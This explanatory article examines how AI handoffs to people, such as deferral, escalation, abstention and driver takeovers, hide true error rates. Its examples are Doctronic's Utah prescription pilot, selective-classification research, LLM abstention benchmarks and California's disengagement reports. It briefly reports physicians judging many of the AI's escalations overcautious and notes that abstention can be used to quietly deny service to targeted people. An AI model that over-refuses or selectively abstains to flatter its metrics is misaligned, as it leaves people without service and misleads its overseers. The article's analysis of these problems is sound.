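# How handoffs to humans hide the true error rates of AI agents

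## What counts as a handoff, and which error rates does it create?

A handoff is any transfer of a case, or part of a case, from an AI system to a person. Self-driving cars, diagnostic programs and software agents all make handoffs, mostly when a case looks difficult or their designers didn't plan for it. Reported error rates usually cover only the cases the AI decided itself, which tend to be easier than the full set, whereas the people the AI is compared with often had to decide every case.

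One small, well-documented example is in Utah, where Doctronic, a health technology company, began using an AI system in January 2026 to renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician had already written. Patients prove who they are, photograph the pill bottle or an old label, and answer questions about side effects, other drugs and recent illness. The AI then either recommends the renewal or escalates the request to a physician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* requires a licensed practitioner to authorize every request during the pilot's first phase.

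TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases over the first five months, and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a lab result.

The 91% describes only the requests that the AI kept, so it does not imply a 9% error rate for AI prescription renewal. The other 28% went to a physician for reasons such as complications or the need for new lab work, and the published figures do not include what the AI would have decided about them. Physicians thought 69% of those escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. Suppose they would have refused a renewal wherever they thought the escalation appropriate. They would then have agreed with a system that renewed every request about 74% of the time. Doctronic's AI would presumably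 do better than that if it could not escalate, so 74% is not an estimate of its accuracy, but it gives some idea of how much the missing 28% could matter.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports a higher figure, 97%. This is the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians found appropriate. The second physician reviewed only cases where the first had asked for more information, so the second review could only raise the figure. The second physician mostly agreed with the AI, however, so part of the original 9% reflects disagreement between physicians. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own, though the state has started an independent review. Utah has meanwhile expanded the experiment, and *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI alongside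 Doctronic's.

### The kinds of handoff

Handoffs differ in who starts them and in whether anyone can count them afterwards.

| Kind | What happens | Who starts it | Record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disengagement | A test driver takes control of a car and the automated mode switches off | The car's software or the driver | An entry in the car's log |
| Remote assistance | Off-site staff advise a driverless car, which stays in control of its own driving | Usually the car | A session log at the company; a count of crashes per mile gives no sign of it |
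| Deferral | The AI leaves a single decision, such as a diagnosis, to a person | The AI | The case, plus the AI's unused guess if the software stores it |
| Escalation | A task agent passes an unfinished task or customer to a person | The agent, the customer or someone else in the process | Usually a ticket or log entry |
| Abstention | The AI declines to answer, whether or not anyone else takes the case | The AI | Sometimes only the refusal message |
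| Exclusion in advance | Designers or regulators keep a whole class of case away from the AI | A rule, before any case arrives | None for the individual case |

Deferral is the simplest of these. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) describes the usual mechanism, a "reject option", in which the model estimates its probability of being wrong and withholds its answer if that probability exceeds a tolerance the user has set. A model unsure whether a tumor is benign would flag the scan for a radiologist.

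Escalation is more complicated because several parties can start one. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) has the AI escalate when it meets conflicting information or too much clinical complexity. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and a pharmacist can send a renewal back to a physician after the AI has approved it. Doctronic must log every decision point and, from the second phase, track patдients' and pharmacists' escalations as separate rates. When a pharmacist escalates a renewal, the AI has already decided the case, so it belongs among the kept cases and counts as an error there if the pharmacist was right to object. Classifying it as a handoff would remove that error from the AI's record.

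Studies disagree on whether coding agents or their users usually start the handoff. A clarifying question counts as a handoff here because it passes part of the task to a person. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions with the company's Claude models. Claude paused to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls*, and it asked about twice as many on highly complex tasks as on simple ones. But *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers, found that agents rarely stopped to ask, while users interrupted them in 4.5% of turns. Those developers had opted into public logging and may not be typical. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that two browser agents, Browser Use's and Perplexity's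 Comet, gave users no way to get involved while a task was running.

Missing records can change a success rate substantially. Sessions in SWE-chat had a mean success rating of 73.2 out of 100, but only sessions that the logging tool captured could be rated. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the mean would fall to 65.9 if users had abandoned 10% of all sessions without leaving a record and those sessions deserved a zero, and to 51.2 if the share were 30%.

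Abstentions easily go missing in this way. When Doctronic's AI cannot verify a patient's identity or read the prescription, it tells the patient it cannot help and gives them a technical support address. No physician receives the case. The company's monthly report must include the numbers of accepted and denied renewals, but the agreement lists no separate count of people turned away at this step. Operators can also abuse abstention. Rabanser shows that they can deny service to a chosen group of people by making a model artificially unsure about them, while the model's overall performance still looks strong.

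Excluding cases in advance leaves the least record of a handoff. Doctronic's AI may renew prescriptions for only 191 common drugs. The list omits controlled substances, and the company left out all injectables for safety. The AI also may not start a new prescription or change a treatment plan. Patients who need any of these still go to a clinician, and the pilot has no case number for them. Utah's 72% is therefore a share of only the requests that met the entry rules. The AI's share of all the state's prescription renewals would be far smaller. In driving, the counterpart to these rules is the operational design domain, meaning the roads, places, weather and hours in which a system's makers intend it to work.

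### Four rates

Coverage is the share of all incoming cases that the AI keeps. It measures how much work the AI saves an employer's staff, and it depends on how the AI is tuned and how busy the staff are, as well as on the AI's ability. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune its system to approve more, now that physicians had found many escalations overcautious. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) works out when an agent that lacks information should keep searching or ask a person. Every question competes for the same person's attention, so the best choice for one agent depends on how busy that person is and on what other agents need. The same agent with the same tasks could therefore have quite different coverage in two offices.

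Error on kept cases is the number of wrong decisions the AI made divided by the number of cases it kept. The technical literature calls this selective risk, and a plot of it against coverage is a risk–coverage curve. This rate matters to a patient whose prescription the AI has just renewed, because it indicates how far to trust a decision the AI made.

Forced error is the error rate the AI would have if it had to decide every case. This rate is useful for judging how good the AI is at the whole job, or for estimating what would happen at a clinic on a night with no physician on call.

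Combined error is the error rate of the AI and the people who receive its handoffs together, measured on the final outcomes of all cases. To judge whether the AI leaves patients better off, a regulator has to compare combined error with the error rate of people working without the AI.

Write c for coverage, A_kept and A_off for the AI's error rates on the kept and the handed-off cases, and P_kept and P_off for people's error rates on the same two sets. Then:

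- forced error = c × A_kept + (1 − c) × A_off
- combined error = c × A_kept + (1 − c) × P_off

The difficult term is A_off, because the AI never finished those cases and someone has to estimate what it would have done.

Researchers have measured such quantities for years in work on "learning to defer", which trains a model together with its rule for handing off cases. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026), for example, reports the whole system's error alongside coverage. But papers use similar names for different measures. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), "classifier accuracy" is calculated without regard to which cases are handed off, so it is the counterpart of forced error. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), the classifier's accuracy covers only the cases it kept, so the two figures aren't comparable. In the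 2020 paper, that accuracy rose from 82% to 95% as the simulated expert became more capable and coverage fell from 89% to 49%.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI receives 1,000 cases, 800 easy and 200 hard. It errs on 2% of the easy cases and 30% of the hard ones. A person errs on 1% and 15%, half the AI's rate on each kind. The AI hands off 150 of the hard cases, along with 50 easy ones it mistakes for hard. Suppose also that people do as well on a handed-off case as they would have if they had handled it from the start, which may be optimistic.

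| Cases | Number | Errors if the AI decides | Errors if people decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy, kept | 750 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Hard, kept | 50 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Easy, handed off | 50 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hard, handed off | 150 | 45 | 22.5 |
| All | 1,000 | 76 | 38 |

The AI keeps 800 of the 1,000 cases, so its coverage is 80%. It makes 30 errors on those 800, an error rate of 3.75%. People who decide all 1,000 cases make errors on 3.8% of them. A press release could truthfully state that the AI makes slightly fewer errors than people do. It could also compare the AI with the staff who take its handoffs, who make 23 errors on 200 cases, or 11.5%. That would make the AI look much better, because the staff's error rate is about three times as high.

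Yet the AI is worse than people on both easy and hard cases. On the 800 cases it kept, people would have erred on 1.9%. Its forced error is 7.6%, twice the human rate across all cases. The combined system makes 30 + 23 = 53 errors, a combined error of 5.3%, so people alone would have served the public better.

This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group disappears or reverses in the combined data. An overall error rate averages the rates on easy and hard cases, weighted by the number of each. Easy cases make up 94% of the cases the AI kept, 80% of the full set that people faced in the first comparison, and only 25% of the cases the staff received. In this example, difficulty changes the error rate fifteenfold, while the choice between AI and person changes it twofold, so a modest difference in case mix is enough to outweigh the difference in skill.

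The same thing happens in real data that doesn't involve AI. In a comparison of two treatments for kidney stones, treatment A succeeded more often on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%), but treatment B succeeded more often overall (83% against 78%). This happened because doctors had tended to give A to the patients with large stones, which were harder to treat.

Handoffs can still be useful. In the example, they reduce the number of errors from the 76 the AI would make alone to 53. They also leave people with 200 cases to decide instead of 1,000, and an organization short of staff might reasonably accept some extra errors in exchange. The mistake is to treat 3.75% as a measure of skill at the whole job.

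A change to the numbers gives a system that beats people outright. Let the AI err on just 0.5% of easy cases, still on 30% of hard ones, and let it hand off exactly the 200 hard cases. Its forced error is 6.4%, well above the human 3.8%. But it makes 4 errors on the easy cases, people make 30 on the hard ones, and combined error comes to 3.4%. What decides the matter follows from the formulas:

- combined error − people's error alone = c × (A_kept − P_kept)

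Handing hard cases to people produces fewer errors than leaving every case to people only if the AI errs less than people would *on the cases it keeps*. In the first example, the overall error rates of 5.3% and 3.8% differ by 0.8 × (3.75% − 1.875%), or 1.5 percentage points.

Handoffs improve on the AI working alone only if the recipient does better than the AI on the cases it hands off, which may not happen. In one test in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, where the "experts" were other machine-learning models, the full system was right 93.4% of the time, but its own classifier would have been right 94.1% of the time if it had answered every case.

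Which cases the AI hands off also matters. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 750 clinical audits, questions such as whether a patient developed kidney injury after a CT scan. Alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. For the AI and clinicians together to reach a target of 76%, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

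## How far can setting hard cases aside lower an error rate?

Setting cases aside can leave the error rate on the remaining cases unchanged or reduce it to zero. This depends on how many cases the AI hands to humans and how well it can identify which of its answers are wrong.

The theory began with machines that read print. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, asked how such a machine should treat characters that wear or noise had corrupted, and allowed it to reject a character instead of guessing. The rule that bears Chow's name compares two costs. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and let declining cost d. If the machine's best answer has probability p of being right, answering costs 1 − p on average. So the machine should:

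- decline when 1 − p > d

A machine should decline to answer when its chance of being wrong exceeds d, the cost of declining divided by the cost of an error. If an error costs a clinic $100 and a second opinion costs $20, then d is 0.2. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) applies Chow's 1970 version of the rule to a yes-or-no question with this value of d. The machine answers "yes" if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers "no" if it is below 0.2, and declines in between. With only two possible answers, the more likely one has at most a 0.5 chance of being wrong, so the machine should always answer if declining costs more than half as much as an error.

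Chow's rule assumes that the true probabilities are known, but real systems can only estimate them. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), the rule no longer gives the best trade-off once those estimates contain errors, and a separate threshold for each class can do better. A survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), also warns against applying the rule to confidence scores estimated from data. Developers can instead try many thresholds on test cases and compare the results.

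### The risk–coverage curve

An AI can lower its error on kept cases by reducing its coverage, and Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses the risk–coverage curve to describe the whole trade-off. To draw the curve, researchers give each test case a confidence score and let the AI keep those that score at least some threshold τ. If τ is very low, the AI keeps everything, and its error on kept cases equals its forced error. As τ rises, the AI drops its least confident answers first, so coverage falls and the error on kept cases usually falls too.

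Somebody still has to choose a point on the curve. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two standard ways to do this: set a maximum error rate and keep as many cases as possible, or set a minimum coverage and make the error rate as low as possible. Either way, the published error rate depends partly on that choice, and a company could report almost any figure along its curve. The error rate on kept cases therefore means little unless the coverage is reported with it.

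### What sets the size of the drop

Rearranging the previous section's formula for forced error gives the drop. With e for forced error and the other symbols as before:

- e − A_kept = ((1 − c) ÷ c) × (A_off − e)

At 80% coverage, the first factor is one quarter, so the AI's error rate falls by one percentage point for every four points by which the error rate on the set-aside cases exceeds the average.

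If an AI sets cases aside at random, its expected error rate on the rest stays the same, however many it sets aside. The error rate falls most when the AI's confidence ranks every right answer above every wrong one. Suppose such an AI would get 90 of 100 cases right. If it keeps the 95 it is most confident about, 5 are wrong, an error rate of 5.3%. If it keeps 90, none are wrong. In general, if a perfectly ranking AI has an error rate of e on all cases and keeps a share c of them, its error rate on those it keeps is 1 − (1 − e)/c. This reaches zero when c falls to 1 − e and stays there for smaller shares.

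Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, attribute the gap between real systems and this ideal to five sources. Some cases are so ambiguous that no one can tell from them whether an answer will be right. The model may be too simple for the task. It may also assign higher confidence to wrong answers than to right ones. A small test set adds noise, and imperfect training or a change in the incoming cases can account for the rest.

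Calibration, a common repair, usually does little to lower the error rate at a given coverage. It adjusts the stated probabilities so that, for example, answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. But the usual methods rescale all the probabilities together, which rarely changes the order of the cases, so the AI keeps nearly the same ones. Rabanser and Papernot found that the order improved meaningfully only with methods that used richer information about each case. Calibration still matters for Chow's rule, because the rule's threshold is a probability and works as intended only if the stated probabilities are accurate.

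Setting aside a model's least confident answers can remove most of its errors if confidence ranks the answers well. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, 2026) describes a language model trained to read reports of clinical trials and judge whether a treatment significantly raised an outcome, significantly lowered it or did neither. On 1,218 test prompts the model made 89 errors, or 7.3%. The 975 answers it was most confident in, 80% of the total, contained 25 errors, or 2.6%. The other 243 contained 64 errors, or 26%, so setting aside a fifth of the answers removed 72% of the errors.

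The 35% of answers in which the model was most confident, 427 in all, contained no errors. The true error rate for such answers could still be as high as about 0.7%, and that limit is probably somewhat higher because several prompts came from the same article. If the model had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, the error-free set would have covered 93% of answers, so its confidence was informative but far from perfect.

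Li also tried sending the least confident fifth to a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, which had no training on the task. Gemma made 76 errors on those 243 prompts, against 64 for Li's own model. The combined error came to 8.3%, higher than the 7.3% that Li's model achieved alone, even though the error on kept cases had fallen by nearly two thirds. (The released model answers everything itself.)

### One number for the whole curve

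Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it (AURC), which is the error rate on kept cases averaged over every coverage from 0 to 1. Lower is better. Li's model had an AURC of 0.0128. Uninformative confidence scores would have given about 0.073, which is the forced error, and a perfect ranking of the same answers would have given 0.003.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) that the area under the risk-coverage curve gives far too much weight to errors made with high confidence. Such an error counts toward the error rate at nearly every coverage level, and at low coverage that rate is averaged over only a few cases. Among 1,000 answers ranked by confidence, an error in 10th place adds almost seven times as much to the area as an error in 500th place. The area can even get worse when the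 classifier or its ranking improves.

Two alternatives also have faults. Subtracting the area for a perfect ranking is meant to isolate the quality of the ranking, but the result still varies with the classifier's overall accuracy. The probability that a right answer receives more confidence than a wrong one does not account for how many answers are wrong.

Traub and colleagues propose averaging a different error rate, which divides errors by all incoming cases. Under their measure, an error ranked 10th by confidence counts only about twice as much as one ranked 500th. When they compared 13 ways of scoring confidence, the new measure substantially changed the ranking of those methods on five of six datasets. This change matters mostly to people developing methods. A hospital that has already fixed its threshold needs the error rate and coverage at that threshold, and Traub and colleagues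 consider the ordinary error rate on kept cases suitable for that.

### Errors per answer and errors per question

Traub and colleagues average the number of errors per question asked, which equals coverage times the error rate on kept cases. This rate is useful because it gives the chance that the system will answer a question wrongly. But it falls whenever the system answers fewer questions. If Li had discarded a random fifth of the model's answers, the error rate on the kept ones would have stayed at about 7.3%, while errors per question would have dropped to just under 6%.

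Something close to this happened in an experiment by Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*. They asked language models 199 questions about biology papers. One model, Qwen3.6, answered first from memory, then with five retrieved documents in its prompt. The counts below for Qwen3.6 and a second model, gpt-oss-20b, come from the published rates.

| Setup | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong per answer given | Wrong per question asked |
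| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6, from memory | 67 | 79 | 53 | 54% | 40% |
| Qwen3.6, five documents | 25 | 25 | 149 | 50% | 13% |
| gpt-oss-20b, from memory | 81 | 87 | 31 | 52% | 44% |
| gpt-oss-20b, full set of tools | 112 | 13 | 74 | 10% | 7% |

With the documents, Qwen3.6 made two thirds fewer errors per question. It also lost 42 of its 67 right answers, and the answers it did give were hardly more reliable than before.

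The choice of denominator can also reverse a ranking. In SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, a grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted (OpenAI, *Introducing SimpleQA*). OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses it to compare gpt-5-thinking-mini, which declined 52% of the questions, with the older o4-mini, which declined 1%. The older model answered slightly more questions correctly (24% against 22%) but far more incorrectly (75% against 26%). OpenAI argues that leaderboards that count only right answers reward guessing.

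The gap is much smaller when only the questions each model answered are counted, with o4-mini wrong 76% of the time and gpt-5-thinking-mini 54%. Both error rates are still lower for gpt-5-thinking-mini, which declines more often, but the two rates rank models differently once other models are included. The right and wrong shares below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and the other columns are calculated from them.

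| Model, without web access | Right | Wrong per question asked | Declined | Wrong per answer given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 74% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |

Measured per question, gpt-5-thinking-mini has the lowest error rate and gpt-5-thinking ranks third, behind a nano model that answers a fifth as many questions correctly. Measured per answer given, gpt-5-thinking has the lowest error rate. The system card labels the per-question figure "hallucination rate", which a reader could easily mistake for the chance that a given answer is false. For the nano model, that chance was 74%, while the per-question rate was 31%.

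OpenAI proposes penalizing wrong answers more than declined ones, as Chow's costs do. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a declined question earns 0, and a wrong answer loses k points. On the figures above, gpt-5-thinking-mini beats o4-mini once k exceeds 0.04, so almost any penalty reverses their accuracy ranking. For gpt-5-thinking-mini to beat gpt-5-thinking, k must exceed about 2.4, which might be right for drug doses but seems steep for trivia. However, this method still scores each model at its current coverage, and gpt-5-thinking could decline more often if its developer wanted it to.

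### Better answers or more declining?

A system's error rate can fall because it declines more or because its answers improve, and new versions often do both. In the experiment by Fischer and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b received a full set of tools for searching and reading papers. Its error on attempted answers fell from 51.8% to 10.4%, while its coverage fell from 84% to 63%. (Most of the 31 questions it left unanswered without tools were runs that ended with no final message, so not all of the missing coverage was a decision to decline.)

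Declining to answer could not alone have lowered the error rate by 41 points. Working from memory, the model had 81 right answers. If it had withheld only wrong answers until 125 remained, as many as it gave with tools, 44 of those would still have been wrong, an error rate of 35%. So at equal coverage, at least 25 of the 41 points must have come from better answers and at most 17 from declining (the figures are rounded).

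Declining questions still matters. If the model with tools had answered the other 74 questions and got them all wrong, its forced error would have been 44%. The published figures don't show how many it would have got right. The source of the improvement is clearer for Qwen3.8, another model in the experiment. Its error on attempted answers fell from 60% to 5% while its coverage fell only from 96% to 92%, so nearly all of the gain came from better answers.

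### Comparing systems at equal coverage

The usual remedy in this literature is to adjust one system's threshold until both systems answer the same share of the questions. Errors per question then equal errors per answer multiplied by that share, so the two measures always rank the systems the same way.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare two imaginary models in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. The first answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right. The second answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first makes far fewer errors, both as a share of its answers and as a share of all questions, but the second might also get 99% right if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

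OpenAI's published figures are enough to tell that gpt-5-thinking would do better than gpt-5-thinking-mini if both answered the same share of questions. The smaller model answers 48% of questions and is wrong on 54% of its answers, or 26% of all questions. If gpt-5-thinking withheld answers at random until it also answered 48%, it would be wrong on 42% of its answers, or 20% of all questions. At the same coverage, o4-mini would be wrong on 76% of its answers if it withheld answers at random and on 50% if it withheld only wrong ones. Since gpt-5-thinking-mini's 54% lies between the two, the published figures are not enough to tell which of these two models would do better.

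Zhang and colleagues applied the method to models that developers had trained to say "I don't know". One of these training methods, TruthRL, rewards a right answer with +1, an abstention with 0 and a wrong answer with −1. They compared it with leaving the original model alone and withholding its least confident answers. They then split the error at coverage c exactly, with r₀ for the original model's forced error:

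- error on kept cases = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

Here G_ans is the net number of wrong answers that training turned into right ones, divided by the number of questions the model still answers. G_dis is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. When the answers don't change, G_ans is zero and this is equivalent to the earlier formula for the drop.

Across nine combinations of model and question set, 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined were ones the original model would have got wrong. The share was 59.5% when a filter withheld answers based on the original model's average word probability. It was 84.6% with semantic entropy, a stronger confidence measure that samples several answers and checks whether they agree in meaning. The training had therefore taught the model to abstain no better than an outside filter could. TruthRL's remaining advantage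 came from better answers, with an average G_ans of 5.1 percentage points.

One approach is to train a model only for accuracy and filter its answers afterwards. With a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations as the filter, this approach had a lower error rate than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons when both answered the same share of questions. Averaged over all 27, its error rate was 1.5 points lower. The advantage came from one reasoning model, and TruthRL did slightly better on average on the other two models.

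Error rates can mislead when systems answer different shares of the questions. On a trivia benchmark with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a model trained with a method called UCPO got 7.4% of its answers wrong, while one trained with TruthRL got 10.8% wrong. But UCPO's model answered 74% of the questions, and TruthRL's answered 90%. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted the threshold of their own system to lower its coverage from 90% to 74%, its error rate fell from 10.8% to 6.0%. Their system therefore matched TruthRL's error rate at 90% coverage and had a lower error rate than UCPO's model at 74%.

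The method needs at least one system with an adjustable threshold. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) points out that some classifiers have a built-in reject option and need retraining for each new rejection rate. Language models trained to abstain have the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with three rewards for abstaining, and in eight of the nine combinations coverage varied by less than five percentage points.

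Even when the share of cases an AI keeps matches the share it can solve, it may keep the wrong ones. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before attempting a math problem, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. One model chose to solve 82.4% of the problems and could solve 81.8%, meaning that at least one of five attempts was right. Yet it made the wrong choice on 21% of the problems. These figures imply that, for every 1,000 problems, it kept about 108 it couldn't solve and delegated about 102 it could.

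Two systems at equal coverage may also keep different cases. If each keeps 80% of the same 1,000 cases, they could have as few as 600 in common. The comparison still shows which system makes fewer errors over the whole stream at that coverage, but not which would do better on a particular kind of case. Restricting the comparison to the shared cases would remove the mismatch, but it would test both systems only on cases that both were confident about.

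## What did California's disengagement reports measure, and why were they dropped?

From 2014 until 2026, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report how often a person took over from the software. These disengagement reports counted handoffs rather than errors, and they did not show what a car would have done if nobody had taken over. The press still often used them to rank the companies.

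The state legislature allowed testing of autonomous cars on public roads in 2012. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued rules for cars with a test driver in 2014 and for cars without one in 2018, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Each holder of a testing permit reported its miles in autonomous mode, its disengagements and their causes every year. Companies did not have to report disengagements in commercial service, which needs a separate deployment permit. By September 2025 Waymo was making more than a million passenger trips a month in California, so the reports left out much of the driving.

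Analysts usually divided the disengagements by the miles driven to get a handoff rate, the closest measure in driving to the share of cases that a diagnostic program refers to a doctor. But a mile is a poor substitute for a case, because the number of hard decisions in a mile can range from none on an empty road to a dozen downtown.

### What counted as a disengagement

When a test driver was in the car, the legal definition, which the Assembly's paper reproduces, counted a switch-off if "a failure of the autonomous technology is detected" or if "the safe operation of the vehicle requires" the driver to take immediate manual control. For a car with nobody at the wheel, a switch-off counted when the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it.

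The word "requires" gave companies a lot of discretion over which takeovers to report. Suppose a car approaches a cyclist a little faster than the test driver likes, and the driver brakes. The car might have slowed down in time on its own. One company might report every such takeover, while another might check the car's log afterwards, conclude that the car would have slowed down in time, and leave the takeover out.

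If drivers took over 100 times in 100,000 miles, a company that counted every takeover would report one disengagement per 1,000 miles. A company that counted only the five it judged necessary would report 0.05 per 1,000 miles, a rate 20 times lower for the same driving.

The California DMV knew about this problem early. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for earlier rules on testing without a driver includes a comment urging the department to give companies more direction, so that their reports of disengagements and crashes would be more specific and consistent.

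### Why the figures could not rank companies

For 2019, Waymo reported 0.076 disengagements per 1,000 miles (about one every 13,000 miles), Cruise 0.082 (about one every 12,000) and Aurora 10.6 (about one every 94). At face value, Aurora's cars needed a person about 140 times as often as Waymo's.

Driving on different roads can by itself produce a large gap in disengagement rates. If two companies use the same software, it might need a takeover once every 10,000 miles in the suburbs and once every 500 miles downtown. The company that does 90% of its driving in the suburbs would then report 0.29 disengagements per 1,000 miles, while the one that does 90% downtown would report 1.81, about six times as many. This is the case-mix problem from the worked example with 1,000 cases, except that here nobody published the mix.

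Multiplied by the twentyfold difference in how companies might read "requires", this sixfold difference could separate the rates of two companies with identical software by a factor of about 125. That is close to the actual gap between Aurora's and Waymo's rates. Waymo's software may well have been much better than Aurora's in 2019, but these figures could not show whether it was. They were even less useful for comparing Waymo with Cruise, whose rates differed by 8%.

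The number of takeovers also depends on the purpose of the testing. A team trying out an unfinished feature expects its drivers to take over often, and a team looking for weaknesses will send its cars where they are likely to fail. A company gathering miles with a finished version will have far fewer takeovers. These are all sensible ways to test, but comparing them by takeovers makes the most demanding program look the worst.

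The count also weighted every disengagement equally. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road sign within 2.5 seconds of its software shutting down. A shutdown like that would add one to a company's total, the same as a driver cautiously tapping the brake near a cyclist.

Publishing disengagement rates gave companies two bad incentives. They could lower their rate by driving many miles on roads their cars already handled well, which would teach them little. They could also lower it by discouraging cautious takeovers, which is more dangerous because a test driver who waits to be sure has less time to prevent a crash. This second incentive existed even if no company told its drivers to wait.

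### The last report

The department published its final set of reports on February 20, 2026. They covered more than 9 million test miles between December 1, 2024 and November 30, 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026). The reports were meant to give insight into each permit holder's own operations and were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", according to the release.

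The reports left out testing in simulation, on private roads and in other states. They also left out systems below Level 3 on SAE International's scale of driving automation. At Level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when asked. Below Level 3, a person has to supervise the whole time. A company whose system was classed as driver assistance therefore had nothing to report, however much of the driving the software did.

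About 4.2 million of the 9 million miles were driverless. Those cars had no test driver, so a disengagement rate that combined testing with and without drivers could fall simply because fewer people were there to take over. The reports were also yearly, so the public learned about a December 2024 disengagement some 14 months later.

### What replaced the reports

On April 28, 2026, the California DMV adopted new rules that replaced disengagement reports with several other measures. The department called the rules the most comprehensive in the country in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The details below come from the two adopted texts, the DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

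| Measure | What counts | During testing | In commercial service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System failures | The person in the driver's seat takes over in response to a malfunction | Monthly, for cars with a test driver | Quarterly, for Level 3 cars |
| Immobilizations | A driverless car stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and someone has to drive or retrieve it | Monthly | Quarterly, for Level 4 and 5 cars |
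| Hard braking | The software brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and cuts speed by at least 3 m/s (about 7 mph), where the limit is 35 mph or more | Monthly | No routine report |
| Miles | Distance driven in autonomous mode | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Crashes | Crashes in California that companies must report to the federal government | On the federal deadlines | On the federal deadlines |

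Most of the testing reports became compulsory 120 days after the rules took effect. If the rules took effect on the day they were adopted, that was in late August 2026. Since July 1, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when a self-driving car appears to break a traffic law, and the company must forward it to the department within 72 hours.

The new measures fill some gaps in the old reports, which did not cover driverless cars blocking traffic in commercial service. According to the California State Assembly, the department knew about such stops only from social media and the news, although San Francisco officials had complained in January 2023 of cars obstructing lanes for minutes to hours. A company must now report how long the car was stopped, how it was moved, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA,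 supported the added details about emergency responders and rail lines.

Hard braking has the advantage that a computer can count it from the car's log, without anyone deciding afterwards whether it was necessary. It is also relevant to crashes. The Assembly's paper cites an analysis in which 58% of the self-driving car crashes reported to the department from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. Companies must name the type of object that made the software brake, and "no recognized object" is one of the options, so the reports should show when cars brake for nothing. But a low count is not always better, because hard braking can be the right response to a child running into the road. The 35 mph threshold also leaves out many city streets.

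Commercial operators must now file their miles as well as their crashes, which gives the department both halves of a crash rate.

### The department's reasons

California originally planned to keep disengagement reports. In a letter, SFMTA (2024) welcomed a draft that would have made them monthly and added reporting requirements for companies in commercial service. The California Legislature's *CA AB3061*, a bill from the 2023–24 session, would have required manufacturers to report collisions, traffic violations and disengagements from July 2025, with fines for breaking the reporting rules, but it did not become law.

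The industry was united against expanding disengagement reports. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules, drivers often disengage the software for routine or discretionary reasons that do not indicate a failure, especially during supervised testing. Companies told the department that disengagements had a weaker link to safety than either system failures or immobilizations. The department agreed and concluded that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

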